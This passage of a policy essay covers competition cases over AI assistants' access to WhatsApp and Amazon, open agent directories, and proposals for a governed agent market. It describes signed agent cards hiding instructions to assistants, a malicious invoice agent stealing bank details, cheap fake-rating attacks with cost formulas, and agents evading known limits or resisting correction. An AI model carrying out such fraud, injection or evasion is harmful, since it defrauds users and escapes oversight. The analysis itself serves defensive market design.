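The order against Meta shows that European competition law can reach AI assistants, but the law applies only to dominant companies, so the Commission had to find that WhatsApp probably dominates consumer messaging in Europe. The Commission used Article 102 of the EU treaty, the general ban on abuse of dominance, because none of the specific obligations in the Digital Markets Act fitted. Steptoe notes, for example, that the Act's rule on opening messaging apps benefits rival messaging services and doesn't cover assistants.

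Meta also made the case easier for regulators by withdrawing access it had already given. When a dominant company refuses access from the start, regulators generally have to prove that competitors can't do without it. They need less proof if the company built the system for others to use. The EU's top court applied this principle to Google's Android Auto, as escadas discusses in *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*. A platform that has never admitted outside agents is therefore harder to challenge legally than one that admitted them and later shut them out, so lawyers may advise new platforms to stay closed.

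Steptoe expects the final decision to depend partly on whether WhatsApp is necessary for assistants or only attractive. OpenAI has other ways to reach people, but a small assistant such as Luzia may not, so evidence about start-ups will probably matter more than evidence about ChatGPT.

The Ninth Circuit did not rely on competition law. Its reasoning about who accesses a site doesn't depend on Amazon's size, so it could also help an agent using a small shop's site. But the court only denied Amazon one legal claim, while the Italian authority and the Commission ordered Meta to give its rivals access.

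### Refusing an agent and ranking it lower

The Italian case was originally about the prominence of Meta AI, not the exclusion of its rivals. Meta had put its assistant at several points in WhatsApp, while anyone who wanted ChatGPT had to find it and start a chat. In November 2025 the Italian authority considered stopping Meta from making its assistant more prominent during the investigation. The order it announced in December only suspended Meta's ban on rivals, and the Commission's order in June also restored their access without changing where Meta AI appears in the app.

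Italy's regulator closed its case in June 2026 because the Commission had extended its own investigation to Italy, as Armellini (2026) reports in *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot*. The Commission's announcements concentrate on access and fees, so it is unclear how closely it will examine Meta AI's prominence in WhatsApp. If it does not address prominence, Meta could comply with an order to admit its rivals and still direct most people to Meta AI.

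Regulators can deal with a refusal more easily than with a low ranking, because a refusal happens on a known date and has a clear remedy. The Commission ordered Meta to restore the old terms less than five months after the ban took effect. A new assistant that is ranked low has no earlier rank to restore, and its developer may never learn why people don't find it. Meta could also defend a prominent button for its own assistant as a convenience for users, an argument it can't make for excluding ChatGPT.

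Amazon ranks the products that Comet sees on its pages, but Comet can compare those products with other shops' and recommend a different seller. A ban on Comet would have kept Amazon's customers relying on Amazon's ranking. With Comet allowed in, Perplexity gains some of Amazon's influence over what they buy, and the Ninth Circuit's ruling doesn't require Perplexity to rank shops fairly.

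## Open agent directories and the proposal for a governed market

Several open directories now let developers list an agent without permission from a company like Meta or Amazon. These directories are fairly good at keeping out impostors but do little about agents that behave badly. Tomašev and colleagues, who think general intelligence may first emerge from networks of narrower agents, want a much stricter market in which every agent has a known owner and a deposit that can be forfeited.

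### Four open directories

The official Model Context Protocol registry holds only descriptions of servers, whose code is in ordinary software libraries or runs on the developer's own machines. According to *The MCP Registry*, which describes the service as still in preview, AI applications are meant to search it indirectly, through marketplaces that copy the list about once an hour and add information. *MCP Registry Aggregators* gives user ratings, download counts and security scans as examples. The maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, and developers can appeal on GitHub. But the project tells anyone who copies the list to "assume minimal-to-no moderation".

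The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents give each other tasks. Google created it and later handed it to the Linux Foundation. Each agent's owner publishes an Agent Card, a file at a fixed address on the owner's website that lists the agent's skills, where to reach it and how to sign in. Nobody else can refuse or delete the card. An assistant that knows the website can fetch the card, but one that knows only what task it needs done has to consult a catalogue. Ghumare (2026) notes in *A2A v1.0* that the protocol has no standard registry and describes skills only by names, tags and examples, so a language model or the developer's own rules must match tasks to agents.

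AGNTCY's directory is spread over servers that different organisations run. It computes each record's identifier from the record's contents, so any change produces a different identifier. A search first finds the identifiers of records that list a given skill, then finds the servers that hold those records. Developers can publish without central approval, and each organisation decides which publishers to trust. An organisation can remove a record from its own server but can't delete copies elsewhere.

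The NANDA index, developed at MIT, relies on verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about an agent. A hospital, for example, could sign a statement that it had tested an agent on medical records. In *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions*, Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues (2025) compare NANDA with the other three directories and with Microsoft's directory for companies' internal agents. Several of these researchers work at MIT or at Cisco, which runs a server for AGNTCY's directory, so the comparison isn't entirely independent.

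| Directory | Who can list | Who can remove | What a check proves | Who ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP registry | Anyone with a GitHub account or web domain | Its maintainers; each marketplace for its own list | The publisher controls the account or domain | Marketplaces |
| A2A Agent Cards | Anyone with a website | The website's owner | The holder of a certain key signed this exact card | Catalogues and assistants |
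| AGNTCY's directory | Anyone whose record a server accepts | Each operator, for its own server | Who signed the record, and that nobody has changed it | Applications and search services |
| NANDA index | Agents' owners | An issuer can withdraw its own credential | A named issuer made a certain claim | Assistants and search services |

### A valid signature on a dishonest agent

To sign an Agent Card, the developer's software puts the card into a standard form, so that the same content always produces the same text. It then signs that text with a secret key, and an assistant checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone copies a bank's card and changes only the address where assistants send requests, the bank's signature no longer matches.

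But the impostor can sign the altered card with a different key, and that signature will be valid too. The assistant therefore also has to check that the key belongs to the bank. Even then, as Ghumare points out, it has to decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

A developer could register a domain, sign a card for an invoice agent, and have the agent copy its customers' bank details. The domain would be real, the signature valid, and the card unaltered, so checking them would not reveal the theft. A signed description can also contain hidden instructions to the assistant that reads it. A directory could ban everything signed with the developer's key, but the developer can make a new key for free and register another domain for a few dollars.

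Signatures protect users better when they cover the software itself. If a user approves one version of a skill file and the assistant checks the file's identifier each time, attackers can't quietly replace the file as they did on skills.sh. Signatures can't do this for an agent that runs on its developer's server, as ChatGPT's plugins do.

### Open listing and concentrated ranking

Anyone can publish a web page, yet most searches go through Google. Agent directories could develop the same way. Suppose an open directory lists 1,000 translation agents, and 80 percent of requests for translation go through one search service that shows ten agents per search. An agent that the service never shows can compete for at most the remaining 20 percent of requests, even though the directory lists it.

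Agentverse, an agent platform built by Fetch.ai, already limits its search results. Dey and Viradecha (2026), in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, cite a count of more than 36,000 registered agents but note that the search interface returns no more than 10,000. A search that matched every agent would leave out over 70 percent of them.

Companies that write the open standards also run search services. Google, which helped develop the ARD specification, offers businesses an Agent Registry that can also restrict which outside agents their own agents contact. Under ARD, a search service can refer an assistant to other search services, which helps newcomers, but the referring service chooses which ones. Jimenez and colleagues found no common standard for exchanging listings between directories built on different software. A developer may therefore have to register with several directories,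 and will probably start with the largest.

Agent ranking need not become as concentrated as web search. If Google's data would help Bing as little as Allcott and colleagues estimated, a small agent search service might compete well without a large competitor's data. Default settings could be the greater obstacle, as they are in web search.

### Standards work and adoption

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, now has a working group on finding agents. Its charter, *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), covers searches such as finding all the agents in a shop, those available to a company's employees, or those a business offers its customers. The charter leaves out ranking, searching the wider internet, managing agents' identities, and judging whether to trust them, though a later charter may add some of these. For now, the group's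 standards will help an assistant find an airline's agent once it has chosen the airline, but private services will still decide which airline to list first.

ARD covers search, but the May 2026 version by Bu and colleagues was a draft proposal. AGNTCY has already built a partial version, an ARD service that can list agents. Ranked search was still planned for that service and worked only through a separate interface.

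A2A's adoption varies greatly by measure. More than 150 organisations support it, according to Dey and Viradecha. In *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, Lane (2026) checked 22,341 web hosts listed in APIs.io, a catalogue of software interfaces. Among the 20,185 hosts that answered, only 65 providers had published an agent card, or about 0.3 percent. Ten cards passed every structural check, and 15 were at an old address where software that follows the current standard won't look.

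Companies can use A2A internally without publishing a card, so both counts can be right. Even some of the valid cards pointed to MCP servers, and Lane concludes that developers want a standard way to describe an agent more than they want A2A itself. Agentverse's 36,000 registrations also don't show how many of those agents people use.

### Buying a reputation for less than a cent

Since signatures don't show how an agent behaves, a directory might add ratings from the agent's customers. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agent registries, collects such ratings without a central operator. It runs on the Ethereum blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. ERC-8004 has one registry for identities, one for feedback, and one through which agents can request independent checks of their work. It has been live on Ethereum since January 2026, and people also use it on two other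 blockchains, BNB Chain and Base.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) reports widespread signs of Sybil attacks on all three. Creating a false reputation took a single feedback record, which cost $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BNB Chain and $0.055 on Ethereum. On Base, one reviewer had left 1,181 records for the same agent. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but it can't detect when an owner uses a second account.

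The registry's built-in summary is a plain average. If *n* honest ratings average *m* on a scale up to 100, the number of false ratings of 100 needed to raise the average to *T* is

false ratings needed = *n*(*T* − *m*) / (100 − *T*)

An agent with ten honest ratings that average 70 needs 20 false top ratings to raise its average to 90. At the prices above, those 20 ratings would cost about 5 cents on Base and $1.10 on Ethereum. But *AgentValve* (2026) reports that on each blockchain, just one top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above 90.

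More than 98 percent of the feedback records contained neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task, according to an analysis that *AgentValve* cites. Many of these ratings may still be honest, but a buyer cannot tell which. The registry for independent checks could help, but it was almost empty when *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) appeared in April.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends limiting how much each reviewer can contribute, linking feedback to transactions that anyone can verify, and adding a defence against Sybil attacks. A limit per reviewer would reduce the 1,181 records to one but wouldn't stop someone with 1,181 accounts. Linking feedback to transactions has a similar weakness, because an owner can hire their own agent through a second account and get the money back. If the market kept a 10 percent commission on a $20 task,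 each false rating would cost $2, and the 20 in the example would cost $40. That is a stronger deterrent than 5 cents, but still a small cost for a fraudster who expects to steal hundreds of dollars.

*AgentValve* proposes limiting how much false identities can influence a payment, so that a buyer's possible loss doesn't grow with the number of accounts an attacker creates. An assistant could also rely only on its own users' experiences. In the simulation by Hong and colleagues, this kind of memory of past experiences reduced the advantage of platforms that exaggerated. It would work best for the largest assistants, which have the most users to learn from.

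### Rules for a governed market

In the market Tomašev and colleagues propose, a central directory gives every agent, including those created by other agents, an unforgeable identifier linked to its owner's verified legal identity. This would make Sybil attacks much more expensive, because a person who can open a thousand accounts for a few dollars can't easily obtain a thousand legal identities. The requirement would also shut out developers who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

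Suppose a firm wants to offer a bookkeeping agent. The firm first proves its identity and registers the agent's role, and the market gives the agent access only to the software and data that a bookkeeper needs. Testers check whether the agent resists manipulation and issue a certificate, which the firm has to renew as tests improve. Only certified agents can take on high-stakes tasks, and the agent must place a deposit with the market before starting one.

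An independent AI system then reviews the agent's conduct. If it finds malice or negligence, the deposit goes to whoever was harmed or to an insurance pool. The market can also revoke the agent's identity, freeze its other deposits and flag its past transactions for investigation. These penalties mean that an agent's reputation determines whether it can enter the market, whereas a low rating on an open directory only makes it less attractive.

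Circuit breakers are automatic limits for dealing with problems that spread faster than people can respond. They might be triggered by a sudden jump in transactions between agents, or by one group taking over most of the computing power. A minor alarm might slow down a few agents or charge them more, while a serious one could pause everything nonessential until someone finds the cause. Tomašev and colleagues want to keep the limits secret because they expect capable agents to learn to stay just below any known limit. But secrecy makes it hard for an honest developer whose agent has been slowed down to find out why or contest it.

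The measures against monopoly apply to agents, their owners and the systems that distribute tasks, which would include routers. Any of these that gathers excessive power or computing resources would face extra inspections and possibly taxes. Tomašev and colleagues are mainly worried about a group of agents strong enough to resist correction, though they also mention economic inequality. They set no threshold for what counts as excessive. For a router, share of requests would be a better measure than computing power, because a router needs little computing power to direct most of a market's requests.

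### Why safer agents can lose business

Safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents cost more to run. Suppose a careful bookkeeping agent costs $1.20 per task and its work is worth $1.50 to a customer. A careless one costs 80 cents, but its work is worth only 90 cents after allowing for occasional disasters. The careful agent creates 30 cents of net value per task, compared with 10 cents for the careless one, so customers and developers could both gain from using the careful one.

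If customers can't tell the two apart, they will pay at most the average value. With *s* as the share of careful agents in the market, that is

highest price = 1.50*s* + 0.90(1 − *s*)

This covers the careful agents' costs only if at least half of all agents are careful. Below that share, they lose money and start to leave, which lowers the average and drives out the rest, a process economists call adverse selection. A router that favours low prices makes it worse. If both agents charged what they cost to run, OpenRouter's inverse square rule would send the careful one only 31 percent of requests.

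Tomašev and colleagues hope that certified agents could charge more. In this example, a customer who can get careless work for 80 cents gains 10 cents from it, and would therefore pay up to $1.40 for work certain to be careful. That leaves 20 cents per task to pay for the certificate. A $10,000 audit adds 1 cent per task for an agent doing a million tasks, but $1 per task for an agent doing 10,000. Certification could therefore replace careless agents with agents from a few large firms, unless small developers get a cheaper test.

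Customers also have to trust the certificate, even though certifiers are paid for issuing it. If testers disagree as much as ClawHub's scanners did, a certificate might depend mainly on which tester the developer chose. Tomašev and colleagues concede that the costs and risks of a complex task are often hard to estimate in advance.

### How large a deposit has to be

A deposit can protect customers who can't judge an agent, because it makes misconduct unprofitable. If misconduct gains *g*, the market catches it with probability *q*, and the agent then loses a deposit *D*, the expected profit is *g* − *qD*. Misconduct doesn't pay if

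*D* > *g* / *q*

If cheating gains an agent $500 and the market catches it one time in five, the deposit must exceed $2,500 to make cheating unprofitable. If the market also recovers the $500 whenever it catches the agent, the deposit must exceed only $2,000. Without that recovery, a market that catches only one case in 50 would need a deposit above $25,000. Tomašev and colleagues suggest no amounts, and any amount would depend on a detection rate nobody knows yet.

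One deposit can't safely cover many tasks at once. An agent that cheats on ten tasks before anyone reacts gains $5,000. If each case has a one in five chance of discovery, the agent has an 89 percent chance of being caught at least once, so its expected loss on a single $2,500 deposit is about $2,230. The market would need a separate deposit for each task, or one that grows with the amount at risk.

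Large deposits also burden honest agents. At 10 percent annual interest, tying up $2,500 for a day costs about 70 cents, which is most of what a one-dollar task earns. A developer whose agent works on 100 tasks at once would need $250,000. If the AI reviewer wrongly takes one honest deposit in 1,000, the average loss is another $2.50 per task. The reviewer is also a target for manipulation, and Tomašev and colleagues want independent bodies to provide such systems and test them strictly.

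An insurer could help small developers by putting up the deposit for them. But a developer who wouldn't lose their own money has less reason to behave well, unless the insurer checks the agent first or charges more after a claim. The insurer would then have a say in which agents can work.

### The power to exclude and the risk of capture

The open directories can do little to protect users from a harmful agent, because an agent removed from one list or server may remain on others. The central directory that Tomašev and colleagues propose could cut an agent off from the whole market at once.

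Whoever controlled that directory could also cut off a competitor or a critic. A government could press the operator of a market's only directory to remove an agent, as American officials pressed Apple to remove the ICEBlock app. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or even the network of agents itself, might take over the directory and use its safety powers against others. They want several independent, accountable overseers, but they don't explain who would appoint the overseers or settle disputes between them.

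Dividing the work would reduce the damage from any one takeover. One body could verify identities, several licensed auditors could certify agents, and competing search services could rank them. Tomašev and colleagues mention licensed private auditors as a way to enforce standards. But this arrangement would also weaken enforcement, since auditors who compete for developers' business have a reason to be lenient, and an agent that one search service drops may stay listed on another.

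The case for central exclusion is strongest for confirmed malware, because delay exposes more users and a narrow rule poses little risk to honest developers. Directories could share a block list limited to malware and proven fraud, publish the reasons for each entry, and let an outside body hear appeals. Such a list would miss agents that are merely careless or biased. But a wider power to exclude would require judgements on which reasonable people disagree, and a captured directory could most easily abuse those judgements.

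### What has been tested

Live directories have tried only simpler measures, such as name checks, signatures and ratings. Open ratings failed in their first large test, on ERC-8004. Outside these directories, Google's identity checks for Android developers are still too new to judge. OpenAI's plugin review resembles certification, but it is hard to assess without published figures.

Deposits, circuit breakers and limits on monopoly are still only proposals for agent markets. Tomašev and colleagues report no trials of them and say that many of their measures still need development. Researchers could start with simulations, for instance by adding deposits to Magentic Marketplace and varying how often cheating is detected.

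Stock exchanges have long used circuit breakers to halt trading, which they can do because they handle every trade. An open directory that only answers searches can't stop agents from trading once they have found each other.
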